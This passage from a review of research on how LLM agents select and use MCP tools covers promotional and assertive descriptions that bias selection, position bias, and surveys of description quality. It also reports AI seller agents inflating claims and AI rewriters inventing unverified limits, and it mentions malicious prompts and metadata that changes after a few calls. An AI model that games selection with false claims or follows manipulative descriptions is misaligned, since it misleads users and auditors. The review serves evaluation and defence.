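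Results for eight other models varied as much. The assertive sentence worked on all ten, most strongly on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, which used the edited tool correctly in 87.2 percent of cases and the original in none. The maintenance claim also had a large effect on o4-mini (83.8 percent against 1.7) but almost none on ToolACE-2-8B (41.3 against 40.5). A developer or auditor who tests wording on one model therefore learns little about its effect on another.

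The two tools differ only in their text and their order is balanced, so the experiment gives good evidence that the edits caused the preferences. But all ten models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the percentages describe older models and may not hold for current ones.

### Clearer descriptions also win

Wang and colleagues tested whether better documentation, like boasting, makes a model more likely to pick a tool. They used gpt-4o-mini, another old model, and gave the tools random identifiers so that names couldn't influence the choice. For each of ten types of server, they had a language model write descriptions that were good or poor on one of four dimensions, while the code stayed the same. They sent 100 requests per type, ranging from "Read file." to a detailed account of which file the user needed and why.

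Functionality, meaning how well a description says what the tool does and when to call it, had the largest effect. Tools whose descriptions did this well received 17.8 percent of selections, against 6.2 percent for those whose descriptions did it badly. Both percentages are low, presumably because several variants competed for each request. The difference was 8.8 percentage points for accuracy, 5.9 for completeness and 1.5 for conciseness. Functionality mattered most when the request was short, and completeness mattered more as requests became more detailed.

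The study counts a description as accurate if it matches the code, but gpt-4o-mini never saw the code. The accuracy result must therefore come from something visible in the text, such as a more specific account of the arguments. A false description with the same amount of detail might have done just as well.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues assembled ten groups of five real servers with similar functions and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group to meet their standard. The model picked the rewritten server 72 percent of the time on average, ranging from 65 percent for location services to 81 percent for file systems. Their baseline was 20 percent, the share each server would get if the model chose evenly.

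However, models seldom choose evenly, even among tools that do the same job. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the model picked each server before the rewrite, so the gain could be larger or smaller than 52 points. The rewrite also changed accuracy, completeness and style at once. The experiment is good evidence that a thorough rewrite can produce a description that the model picks far more often than the alternatives, but weaker evidence of how much the rewrite added.

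### Newer models

The assertive sentence still works on more recent models. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026), by a different Wang, tested it on GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models that had to choose exactly one of two tools. The sentence raised the edited tool's share of choices by 49 and 38 percentage points, respectively. Two identical tools would each get half the choices over both orders, so GPT-5.4-nano must have picked the edited tool almost every time.

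Wang's main experiment used praise alone, without any instruction to call the tool. The phrases were superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), claims of popularity, endorsements by unnamed experts, and promises of happy users. With all four combined, the praised tool's share rose from 53 to 96 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and from 47 to 90 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. A checkable fact, such as a weather forecast's resolution, had about the same effect as a single superlative.

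Wang fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and held back some task types for a final test. In that test, the combined praise still added 35 and 31 points. No single kind of praise had a statistically clear effect, but the test was too small to detect effects below about 16 to 26 points.

In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a tool described in sales copy over one described neutrally in about 68 percent of trials, compared with over 95 percent for DeepSeek-V3. No single kind of praise had much effect on Claude. The sales copy was also longer and hinted at extra capabilities, so the models may have preferred it partly because it seemed more informative.

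Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, compared descriptions with the other parts of a tool's definition. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus on five tasks, such as sending an email. The competing tools differed in one field only: server name, tool name, description or schema. To separate the effect of the field from that of position, the researchers fitted this formula for the probability that a model picks the tool in position $i$:

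$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta x_i + \gamma_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta x_j + \gamma_j)}$$

Each field came in two versions. For names and schemas, $x_i$ is 1 if the tool has the version more common among real tools for the task, and 0 otherwise. For descriptions, $x_i$ is 1 for the fuller version and 0 for the brief one. The coefficient $\beta$ measures the effect of the common or fuller version, and $\gamma_i$ measures the advantage of the tool's position. Between two tools in equally good positions, having that version multiplies a tool's odds of being picked over the other by $e^{\beta}$.

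Schemas had the largest effects, with a median coefficient of 3.82, which multiplies the odds by about 46. The median for server names was 1.48, which multiplies the odds by about 4, and tool names rarely mattered. Descriptions that explained arguments or results clearly helped in 21 of 30 model-task combinations and clearly hurt in none.

When an email tool named its recipient field `recipient_id` instead of `to`, the five models picked the tool in only 1 to 10 percent of trials. When the field was named `receiver`, they picked it in 35 to 51 percent, close to an even share. The models seem to have treated `recipient_id` as a field for an identifier instead of an email address, since the drop disappeared once both fields had the same description.

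Li and colleagues improved the descriptions by adding explanations and did not test boasts or commands. Their results therefore don't conflict with those of Faghih and colleagues, and they don't show that schemas generally matter more than descriptions.

*BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which studied real listings instead of edited copies, fits less well with these findings. The researchers collected ten groups of five APIs (services that other programs can call), where all the APIs in a group did the same job, such as translation. They sent seven models 100 requests per group. Promotional wording had little consistent relation to how often a model chose an API. The best predictor was how closely the description matched the request in meaning, although all the measured features together explained less than 40 percent of the variation.

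Both findings can be true. Ordinary listings may contain few sentences as blunt as the one that changed GPT-4.1's choices, and 50 APIs are too few to reveal a moderate effect. An edit can therefore have a large effect even if differences in wording explain little about which tools models pick from an existing catalogue.

### Position remains a problem

Li and colleagues found that when two tools for placing orders differed only in the server's or tool's name, all five models picked the one listed first in 92 to 100 percent of trials. In Wang's study, listing one of two identical tools first instead of second raised its share of selections by about 72 percentage points for both GPT-5.4 models.

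The bias can favour either the first or the second tool. In Wang's exploratory trials, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two identically described tools 79 percent of the time, but in the order-placing test by Li and colleagues it always picked the first when only names or descriptions differed. The two studies used different requests and settings, so the direction of the bias apparently isn't fixed for a given model. An experimenter therefore needs to balance the tool order in every new test, even for a model others have already measured.

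A real difference between tools can outweigh the order in which they appear. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra field for a CC recipient. When the request required a CC, all five models chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it came second.

### When a biased choice harms the user

Most of these experiments use pairs of tools that do exactly the same thing, so the user loses nothing when the model prefers one, though the other tool's developer loses traffic. Such pairs are artificial, but comparable tools are common. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, sorted 1.3 million MCP tools by function and found that 98.5 percent had at least one comparable alternative and 74.1 percent had at least 20. An agent would rarely have all the alternatives loaded at once, but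 a tool search could return several.

In 41 percent of the pairs of comparable tools that Tang, Chen and Xiao examined, one tool's code was more than 2.5 times as complex as the other's. Security alerts were often concentrated in a few of the alternatives. A model that chooses a tool based on the wording of its description could therefore expose a user to worse code, even when both tools complete the task.

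Wang tested harm more directly by praising the tool that was worse for the task. When that tool covered the wrong region or language, neither GPT-5.4 model ever chose it, at any level of praise. But when it had a numeric limit too low for the task, praise raised the rate at which GPT-5.4-nano chose it from 16 to 51 percent, and GPT-5.4-mini from 0 to 21 percent. In the worst case, the task involved a 300 MB file, and one tool had a 5 MB limit while the other had a 2 GB limit. GPT-5.4-nano chose the 5 MB tool 50 percent of the time without praise and 80 percent with it. Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing them, and few tasks had numeric limits, so the pattern needs another test.

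Stronger models are much better at resisting misleading descriptions, though not uniformly. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) placed misleading lookalikes among real tools. When asked to "Convert 5 miles to kilometres", GPT-4.1 ignored the ordinary converter and called one that advertised "research-grade" power. The six commercial models called lookalikes with such exaggerated claims in about 22 percent of the tasks that included them, a higher rate than for any other type of lookalike. Across all types, the average share of calls per task that went to lookalikes was 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, 18 percent for GPT-5.2 and 31 percent for GPT-4.1. Models that called more lookalikes also tended to fail more tasks.

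The most realistic test is *Toolflation*, by Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), which used real tools of very unequal quality. It tested ten tools that claimed to supply Amazon data and ten that claimed to supply Instagram data, running each on 30 products or accounts to see which questions the tool could answer. On Amazon, the best tool could answer 92 percent of the questions and four could answer none. Two current coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, then chose a tool for each question from the descriptions alone.

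Other agents acted as sellers and could rewrite the descriptions after each round. Their only instruction was to get their tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty or exaggeration. Every model that played the seller ended up claiming more types of data in its descriptions, including some that the tools usually failed to return. With four of the five seller models, the buyers still chose well enough to answer as many questions as before.

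With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the buyers' success rate on Amazon fell from 89 percent to about 30, close to the 28 percent expected from random choice. On Instagram it fell from 77 to 40 percent. The sellers had copied each other's claims until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, so buyers could fail even without a bias towards praise, and they fell back on list position. The experiment also left out some protections, since the buyers saw no schemas, vendor names or usage counts.

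### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to shuffle the tools before each request. This stops one developer from always benefiting from the first position, but it neither helps the model choose a better tool nor reduces the effect of wording.

Blankenstein and colleagues also take the final choice away from the model. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first lists the tools that can handle the request, and the program then picks one at random. In their tests, 99.6 percent of the tools it listed were suitable, and it found 88.6 percent of all suitable tools. Random choice makes the competition between tools fairer, but it ignores real differences in speed, price or security. The small model still relies on the descriptions, so a tool whose description falsely says it can do the job could make the list.

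Another approach is to have a model rewrite every description in neutral language before the agent reads it. *ToolTweak* (2025) reports that this lowered the selection rate of tools with hand-written promotional endings to close to the 20 percent expected by chance among five tools. Rewriting worked less well against descriptions that an automated attack had optimised to win selections.

Wang's results support removing sales language and stating limits in separate fields. On tasks with numeric limits, GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool 49 percent of the time when the other tool's description contained praise, and 88 percent of the time with separate fields and no praise. Adding the fields but keeping the praise raised the share to 75 percent, about two thirds of the full gain. Removing the praise but keeping ordinary prose raised it to 84 percent, so the fields seem to have helped mainly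 by weakening the effect of the praise. The fields would also need checking, since a developer can put a false number in a field as easily as in a sentence.

Warnings to the agent had less effect. In Wang's exploratory experiment, a note that some tools came from commercial partners clearly affected only one of five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. A "Sponsored" label on the promoted tool reduced how often four of the five chose it by 26 to 34 percentage points, but most models still chose it more than half the time.

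Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording would be enough, because a tool's description still need not match what the tool does. They propose giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in earlier use, collected from other agents by a trusted third party or a decentralised system. They did not build or test such a record. It would contain no information about a new tool, and its operator would have to prevent developers from submitting false reports about their own tools.

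## Experiments on rewriting descriptions to improve task success

An agent that picks the right tool can still fail its task, for example by sending a date in the wrong format. Several groups have tested whether rewriting tool descriptions helps agents complete whole tasks. It often does, though the size of the improvement varies widely, and none of the tests checked whether the new descriptions were true.

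### Filling in the missing parts

Hasan and colleagues, who found weaknesses in nearly all the MCP descriptions they scored, used a model to repair the descriptions in MCP-Universe. This benchmark has 202 tools and 231 tasks in six domains, such as finance and web search.

GPT-4.1 mini first rewrote each description to cover the tool's purpose, when and how to use it, its limitations and the meaning of its arguments. The researchers then wrote at least two tasks per tool by hand, one that should succeed and one that should return an error or nothing, and ran them in Claude Desktop. One run showed that the Yahoo Finance price tool returns nothing if the start and end dates are the same. Finally, GPT-4.1 mini used the logs from these runs to add examples and further limitations to the descriptions. During the experiment, the client replaced the original descriptions with the rewritten ones,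 so the servers' code stayed the same.

Programs scored the results, with an average of 3.3 checks per task. A task counted as a success only if it passed every check.

| Model | Success, original text | Success, new text | Steps per task, original text | Steps per task, new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
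| Qwen3-Next-80B | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

Rewriting the descriptions raised task success by a median of 5.85 percentage points and the number of steps by a median of 67.46 percent. Extra steps take more time and money, although some led to partial progress. In one map task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps instead of 9 and passed 10 of 11 checks instead of 8, but the task still counted as a failure.

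The success rate rose in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and domain and fell in 4. Qwen3-Coder had the largest gain, from 40 to 72.5 percent in finance. The median change across the 23 combinations that ran was only 2.57 points, so a developer working in a single domain should expect a smaller gain than the headline figure.

To save money, Hasan and colleagues ran only Qwen3-Next with both the original and the rewritten descriptions. For the other three models, they took the original scores from the MCP-Universe paper. Qwen3-Next's gain is therefore the best evidence that rewriting helped. It completed 36 tasks with the original descriptions and 49 with the rewritten ones, a statistically significant difference, and 6 of the 13 extra tasks were in finance.

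The evidence that better descriptions make agents take more steps is weaker, because Qwen3-Next took about a quarter fewer steps. It received shorter descriptions than the other models, without examples or explanations of arguments, to fit its smaller context window. The other models' extra steps may have come from their longer descriptions or from some difference between the two research teams' setups.

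The regressions are also less worrying than they sound. Judging by the percentages, three of the four amounted to one task each. In the fourth, GLM-4.5 lost 5 of 55 web search tasks, but the researchers had also switched to a different search server.

### Shorter descriptions and examples

Hasan and colleagues then removed parts of the new descriptions to see which ones mattered. They chose three combinations of model and domain where the full rewrite had helped and two where it had hurt. The table gives the success rates, including those for the original descriptions.

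| Description | Finance, GPT-4.1 | Maps, GPT-4.1 | Code repositories, Qwen3-Coder | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder | Web search, GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| All five parts | 57.5% | 31.0% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| All except examples | 55.0% | 26.7% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and guidelines | 67.5% | 20.0% | 18.2% | 15.8% | 12.7% |
| Purpose and limitations | 47.5% | 24.5% | 18.2% | 21.1% | 16.4% |
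| Purpose and examples | 62.5% | 17.8% | 18.2% | 26.3% | 10.9% |
| Purpose and arguments | 40.0% | 20.0% | 6.1% | 15.8% | 18.2% |

No version was best in every column, and none beat the original in the last two. Shorter versions often did as well as the full one. With the best shorter version in each column, the agents solved 61 of 192 tasks, compared with 57 for the full text. This comparison favours the shorter versions because the researchers picked the best ones after seeing the results.

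The finance results suggest why adding text can hurt. The guidelines for the price tool contained useful facts, such as the need to set the end date one day later than expected, but the limitations included the remark that "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1 mini apparently wrote this because its source material was contradictory, and the agent had no way to resolve the contradiction.

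Success fell in three of the five columns when the examples were removed, but the harm was not statistically detectable. With only 19 to 55 tasks in each column, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hasan and colleagues report that Anthropic treats examples as less important than explanation, while a survey of research on tool use describes them as helpful. The results fit Anthropic's view slightly better, but they don't show that examples are useless. A description with only a purpose and examples came second in finance and did better than any other rewrite in 3D design.

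### Training a model to rewrite descriptions

Running every tool by hand is impractical for a catalogue of thousands. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, trained a small model to improve a description without running the tool. The training had five steps:

1. An agent called real web services from ToolBench, a public collection, to find out which ones worked and how to call them. The researchers used 991 tools for training and set aside 4,585 for testing.
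2. A language model wrote 2,189 requests for the training tools. Each needed several tools in sequence, with later calls depending on earlier results.
3. An agent attempted the requests, and the researchers saved its successes and failures.
4. A language model rewrote each tool's description according to general guidelines. It then revised the text using rules drawn from the failures, such as which formats an argument accepts.
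5. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, to produce these final descriptions from the original ones. At first, 90 percent of the training examples included a summary of the agent's attempts. In the second stage, only 10 percent did.

The change in the last step was meant to teach the model what agents typically need to know about a tool, and then make it supply that information without seeing any attempts. The finished rewriter, Trace-Free+, receives only a tool's name, schema and existing description.

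The researchers tested Trace-Free+ with GPT-4.1 as the agent, on tools absent from the training. For requests that needed several steps, the success rate rose from 33.5 percent with the original descriptions to 44.6 percent. Rewriting by the general guidelines alone reached 41.5 percent, so most of the gain didn't require the special training. For single-step requests, the success rate was 61.6 percent with the guidelines, 60.7 percent with Trace-Free+ and 59.2 percent with the original descriptions.

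Trace-Free+ had a clearer advantage on two sets of tools from another benchmark. Success rose from 49.5 to 74.9 percent for a film database and from 34.9 to 49.3 percent for Spotify, well above what the guidelines achieved. On the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, Trace-Free+ descriptions raised the scores of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 to 2.4 points.

In the main tests, the researchers called the correct tool at every step even if the agent had chosen a different one, so early mistakes didn't affect later steps. They also ran a more realistic test without this correction and with up to 150 unneeded tools added to the list. In that test, the rewritten descriptions raised success by an average of 60.89 percent relative to the originals. Clear descriptions probably matter more when the agent has many tools to rule out.

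### Rewrites that add little or do harm

Rewriting a description has less to gain when someone has already tuned it. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, worked on a Microsoft group chat agent that chooses among nine skills. They gave a language model a list of requests that the agent had wrongly sent to a skill or wrongly failed to send to it, and asked for a new description. They scored the result by F1, which combines precision and recall. One rewrite reached 79.2 percent, against 79.4 for the hand-tuned descriptions, and up to ten rounds of revision did no better. The automated process did save labour, taking under 4 minutes where tuning one skill by hand took 120.

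On ToolBench, descriptions that a model wrote without the list of errors lowered F1 by 0.8 to 1.4 points when the agent chose from a short fixed set of tools. They raised F1 by 1.5 to 2.1 points when the agent first had to search about 16,000 tools, perhaps because the fuller text gave the search more words to match. Zhou and colleagues also found that no rewrite could separate two skills whose functions really overlapped.

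Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) at Netflix made the most careful measurements. In *AT-AT*, they gave a coding agent records of earlier runs and let it edit both the descriptions and the code of a set of customer service tools. They ran each test task 30 times with the original tools and 30 times with the edited ones, because an agent's results vary from run to run.

Success rose by 7.25 percentage points on telecom tasks, the only statistically significant gain. It rose by about 7 points on airline tasks and fell slightly on retail tasks, but chance could explain both changes. When the coding agent could edit only descriptions, it did substantially worse on telecom and airline tasks, although it had less direct access to the earlier runs. An older method of rewriting descriptions, which the researchers adapted for the comparison, significantly lowered success on telecom tasks.

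Changing a tool's code helps because it changes the information a call returns, which rewriting its description cannot do. One telecom tool returned how much data a customer had used and the plan's limit, so the agent had to work out whether any remained. A version that also returns the remaining amount removes that step.

Rewriting only the tool descriptions on three MCP servers in use at Netflix lowered cost or error rates on all three and raised the number of completed test tasks on one.

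### Adding security warnings

Some rewrites aim to stop an agent from sending arguments that exploit taint-style vulnerabilities, which let untrusted input reach a sensitive operation such as a system command or a database query. For example, one MCP tool converts web pages to text, but it would also fetch pages from the server's private network if an attacker got the agent to send it an address on that network.

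In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 reported vulnerabilities in MCP servers, 43 of them taint-style. (A different Shi led the study of descriptions that don't match their code.) Repairs changed an average of 204 lines of code, and 4 of the 41 repaired vulnerabilities could still be exploited. The researchers therefore tried adding warnings to the descriptions instead.

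SpellSmith reads a tool's metadata and predicts which arguments an attacker could abuse. It then adds a warning that covers the sensitive operation, the risky arguments, the likely type of flaw and the kinds of request to refuse. An optional second stage prompts the model to reconsider each call before it runs.

The researchers wrote 792 malicious prompts for 130 tools and tested them on GPT-4o, an old model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

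| Warning in the description | Warning only | With reconsideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.61% | 2.19% |
| General warning about such flaws | 21.63% | 0.67% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 9.89% | 0.17% |
| Warning about the flaw SpellSmith identified | 6.69% | 0.04% |

These attacks work through the arguments the model sends, so the warnings clearly changed GPT-4o's behaviour. But the figures don't separate calls with safer arguments from refusals to call the tool. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, and the researchers report no test with harmless requests, so a developer can't tell from this experiment how much useful work the warnings would block. Reconsideration without any warning stopped more attacks than the best warning did alone.

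A deliberately false warning worked better than a general one. Shi and colleagues don't explain why, but a specific warning may make a model more cautious about the whole tool, even if it names the wrong flaw. This gives auditors direct evidence that false text can improve a score.

### Higher success does not mean greater accuracy

Guo and colleagues print several descriptions that Trace-Free+ rewrote, including one for a tool that rates how easy a place is to get around on foot, by bicycle or by public transport. The original listed "movie, series, episode" as values for the output format, apparently copied from a film service. The new description gives plausible formats. It also specifies that agents should set the `bike` and `transit` options to exactly "1" and should not URL-encode the address (replace spaces and other special characters with codes), whereas the original called for a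 URL-encoded address.

The rewriter hadn't called this tool or read its code, so it had no evidence for that reversal. Some of its additions are safe, such as the 90-degree limit on latitude, but the others are guesses. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriter may invent limits that the server doesn't enforce, but they did not measure how often it does. In a check of media and finance tools, the share of descriptions that stated restrictions on arguments rose from 9.9 to 94.2 percent.

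A tool description with a false restriction can easily pass a benchmark. For a tool that lists a player's video game trophies, Trace-Free+ added a maximum of 100 results per request, where the original description gave only a default of 50. If the server actually allows 500, an agent that follows the new description will request 100, the call will work, and the test will count as a success. But a user who wanted the full list may get only part of it, or wait for more calls than necessary.

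The cause lies in what these methods optimise. Ravichandran and colleagues write their goal as a formula, which in simplified form is

$$(D^*, C^*) = \arg\max_{D,\,C}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(\tau, x)\right]$$

where $D$ is the set of descriptions, $C$ is the tools' code, $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the record of an agent's attempt and $r$ is the score for that attempt. The method looks for the descriptions and code with the highest average score over many agents and tasks. The formula has no term for whether $D$ is true of $C$. Their coding agent can read the code, which should help it avoid mistakes, but the automatic check on its edits covers only whether the code is still valid and whether the agent kept to the permitted files. Zhou and colleagues' process has even less to go on, since it writes the first description from the skill's name and revises it from a list of wrongly routed requests.

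Benchmarks catch some false statements. If a description gives the wrong date format, calls fail and the score drops. But benchmarks catch an error only if it makes a task fail, and undeclared side effects, like the weather tool's reports to an analytics service, usually don't. An optimiser might even remove an accurate note about a side effect if agents called the tool more readily without it, though none of these studies looked for this.

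Scoring the text doesn't solve this either. After Hasan and colleagues rewrote the descriptions, three language models gave them median scores of 4.7 to 5 out of 5 on every criterion. The judges saw only the tools' metadata, and one of them, GPT-4.1 mini, had written the new text.

An auditor therefore has to treat every factual statement in a rewritten description as a new claim, even if the original was accurate and the agent now performs better. Some claims are easy to check. For example, one call with `bike` set to "true" would show whether the transport tool accepts only "1".

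## Surveys that score description text

Researchers have estimated how common poor descriptions are by collecting tool metadata in bulk and grading it with language models. Hasan and colleagues found at least one weakness in 97.1 percent of the tools they surveyed. Wang and colleagues report that about 73 percent of the servers they studied had repeated tool names. Both figures look less alarming given how the researchers defined and counted the weaknesses.

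### Querying servers or parsing code

Hasan and colleagues used a program to send each running server a `tools/list` request, as an ordinary client would, and save the reply. This works for servers written in any programming language and for those whose code is private, such as PayPal's. It also captures the text a model would receive, including anything the server assembles while running.

The drawback is that every server has to be running. Some need an account or an access key, and starting the others means running strangers' code. Microsoft's survey of tool names had to leave out servers that wouldn't start. A single request also misses any later changes. It would have recorded only the harmless text of productivity-suite, the server that changed its metadata after three calls.

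Wang and colleagues worked from source code instead. They converted each program into a syntax tree, a structured representation of its statements, and searched the tree for statements that register a tool. In Python this is often the line `@mcp.tool()`. In JavaScript and TypeScript it is usually a call to `server.tool`, which they found in 3,681 servers. They added patterns until they found no new ones, but left out up to 1,678 servers with custom registration code.

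Parsing is safer than running unknown servers, and it pairs each description with the code behind it. But it can't cover servers whose code is private, and it may miss descriptions built at run time.

Tang and colleagues built the largest collection, also from source code, because marketplaces rarely list the tools on a server. They gathered 414,733 records from 17 marketplaces. Of these, 368,754 led to a usable code repository, but many led to the same one, leaving 124,267 different projects. An audit that counted listings would therefore count each project's descriptions about three times on average. The researchers parsed the 89 percent of projects written in the seven most common programming languages and extracted 1,328,233 tools.

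### Six components and a pass mark

Hasan and colleagues graded 856 tools on 103 servers, collected by August 2025. They took the servers from four earlier studies that tested agents on real MCP servers, so the sample favours servers that researchers already knew. Companies such as GitHub and Microsoft maintained 23 of the 103 servers, and the open-source community maintained the rest.

The rubric scores six components from 1 to 5. A score below 3 counts as a "description smell", a term adapted from "code smell", which in software engineering means a sign of weakness that isn't necessarily an error. The table gives shortened criteria and the share of tools that failed each one.

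| Component | Score of 1 | Score of 3 | Tools below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unclear or missing | Basic explanation, no detail on behaviour or output | 56.0% |
| Usage guidelines | None | Context implied, no explicit boundaries | 89.3% |
| Limitations | None | Vague or incomplete | 89.8% |
| Parameter explanation | None, or only in the schema | Basic information, no effect on behaviour | 84.3% |
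| Length and completeness | Phrase or fragment | Two to three sentences, somewhat complete | 79.1% |
| Examples | Examples with no explanation | Even mix of examples and explanation | 77.9% |

Three small models did the grading: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 3.5 and Qwen3-30B. Each gave every component a score, and the researchers recorded a smell if the average fell below the pass mark:

$$\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{3} < 3$$

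A single judge can therefore decide a borderline case. When three judges scored the purpose of a tool called `airbnb_search`, two gave it a 3 and one gave it a 2. The average was about 2.7, so the tool failed.

The three judge models mostly agreed with each other. Their intraclass correlation, which approaches 1 when raters give each item the same score, was between 0.76 and 0.90 for five components and 0.62 for examples. But Hasan and colleagues report no comparison between the models' scores and human ones, and models can agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long text. The paper's human agreement figure of 0.92 measures how consistently two authors sorted the advice from which they built the rubric.

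The researchers argue that models are suitable judges because models are the ones that read tool descriptions. This is reasonable up to a point, but grading a text against a checklist differs from using it to complete a task. A better test of the rubric is whether agents do worse with low-scoring descriptions. The rewriting experiments only partly support the rubric, because repairing the smells raised task success modestly and unevenly.

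Some of the criteria also have a narrow basis. The researchers drew the criteria from Anthropic's documentation and 15 other sources that an AI research tool had found, including blog posts and Reddit discussions. Nine of the 15 mentioned purpose, but only two mentioned limitations, and the paper's reference list credits both to Anthropic. The most common smell in the survey, a failure to state limitations, is thus a departure from one company's advice, which may well be good but isn't a consensus among developers.

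### Scoring a four-word description

One of the low-scoring descriptions that Hasan and colleagues print belongs to `create_invoice`, a tool on PayPal's official server. The whole text is "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." They don't print the judges' scores for it, but the wording of the rubric leads to roughly these:

| Component | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 2 or 3 | Names the action and suggests that the result is a link, but leaves open whether the tool also sends the invoice |
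| Usage guidelines | 1 | None |
| Limitations | 1 | None |
| Parameter explanation | 1 | Mentions no arguments |
| Length and completeness | 1 | A fragment |
| Examples | Unclear | Contains no examples, and the rubric has no score for a thin description without any |

The description fails at least four components. A developer could fix most of them by adding a paragraph, and some of the additions would probably help an agent. For instance, an agent that doesn't know whether the tool sends the invoice might send it twice or not at all.

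The low score for parameters is less informative. The rubric gives a 1 if the explanations are "only provided in schema form", even though the model receives the schema together with the description. The `weather_current` tool, whose schema explains both of its arguments, would get a 1. The 84.3 percent of tools with "opaque parameters" may therefore include many whose schemas explain their arguments adequately.

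The examples score is odd for a different reason. Under the rubric, a description that explains itself needs no examples, and low scores are for descriptions that rely too much on examples. Few descriptions are likely to do that, yet 77.9 percent failed. The judges apparently marked down short descriptions for having no examples, or for being short, which the length component already penalises.

### Why nearly every tool fails

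A tool counts as free of smells only if it passes every component. Of the 856 tools, 376 had a clear enough purpose. Only 89 of those also had adequate usage guidelines, 64 of the 89 also stated their limitations, and 26 of the 64 also explained their arguments. In total, 25 tools, or 2.9 percent, passed every component. The headline figure of 97.1 percent is the share that failed at least one.

The 97.1 percent figure therefore mainly reflects how demanding the whole checklist is. A tool with one simple function and no important limitations could fail it without causing an agent any trouble. The 56 percent with an unclear purpose is more worrying, since a model can hardly choose well when a description doesn't make clear what the tool does, though that figure also includes borderline cases like `airbnb_search`.

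Official and community servers did not differ significantly on any component. The comparison included only 23 official servers, so it could have missed a moderate difference, but it gives no reason to assume that a large company's descriptions are better.

In their study of security warnings, Shi and colleagues sorted the descriptions of 1,856 MCP tools into four levels: empty, basic function only, operational constraints included, and explicit security guidance included. They placed 27.75 percent in the third level and 7 percent in the fourth. About 35 percent of their tools therefore stated some restriction on use, while about 10 percent of those Hasan and colleagues studied passed their limitations test. The two studies used different samples and different standards, as Shi and colleagues counted any input requirement as a constraint.

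### Eighteen categories from 10,831 servers

Wang and colleagues first listed the qualities a description should have, drawing on software documentation standards and research on poor documentation. To find categories of failure, they had gpt-4o-mini compare each tool's description with its code and list the problems. The model put each problem in an existing category if it was similar enough and otherwise created a new one. The researchers then matched the categories by hand to four of the listed qualities, which became the dimensions of their standard.

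| Dimension | Categories, with counts |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong argument meaning (3,449); unclear boundaries (1,137); undeclared behaviour (931); behaviour that doesn't exist (572); wrong argument type (203); inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool names (7,894); confusing description of function (3,572); no conditions for use (2,972); confusing conditions for use (1,583) |
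| Information completeness | No description of return values (3,093); no description of arguments (1,285); missing side effects (773); no argument type (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant details (2,904); overuse of technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); repeated description of function (154) |

Unlike the rubric of Hasan and colleagues, this taxonomy covers accuracy as well as clarity, because the model was given the code, and it penalises excess text. But Wang and colleagues don't report how often a person would agree with the model's labels. Some categories also overlap. An undocumented file write, for example, could fall under "undeclared behaviour" or "missing side effects". And since the model built the list of categories as it worked through the tools, a different order of tools might have produced different categories.

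The counts are hard to turn into rates. Wang and colleagues calculate 73 percent for repeated names by dividing 7,894 by 10,831, the number of servers in the collection. But their breakdown by programming language classes 2,436 of them as "Invalid", and the registration methods they list account for at most 8,434 servers. If tools could be counted on only 8,434 servers, the rate would be 94 percent.

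The paper also describes its counts variously as servers, cases and tools, so it is unclear what they refer to. The difference matters because servers usually have several tools, about eight on average in Hasan and colleagues' sample. If 3,449 is the number of servers that misstate the meaning of an argument, they make up 32 percent of the collection. If it is the number of tools, and 8,434 servers have eight tools each, the share is closer to 5 percent of tools. Wang and colleagues don't give the total number of tools, so a reader can't tell which percentage is right.

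Both surveys are also old for such a new field. Wang and colleagues collected their sample of servers in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release.

### Is a repeated name a defect?

Wang and colleagues treat repeated names as a sign that developers use generic labels such as `read_file`, which a model can't tell apart. But their count, like Microsoft's survey, covers a whole collection, and a repeated name causes trouble only when the same agent has access to both tools.

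The measure also depends on the size of the collection. As a researcher gathers more servers, any given name becomes more likely to appear twice, even if developers change nothing. Copies of the same project add more repeats.

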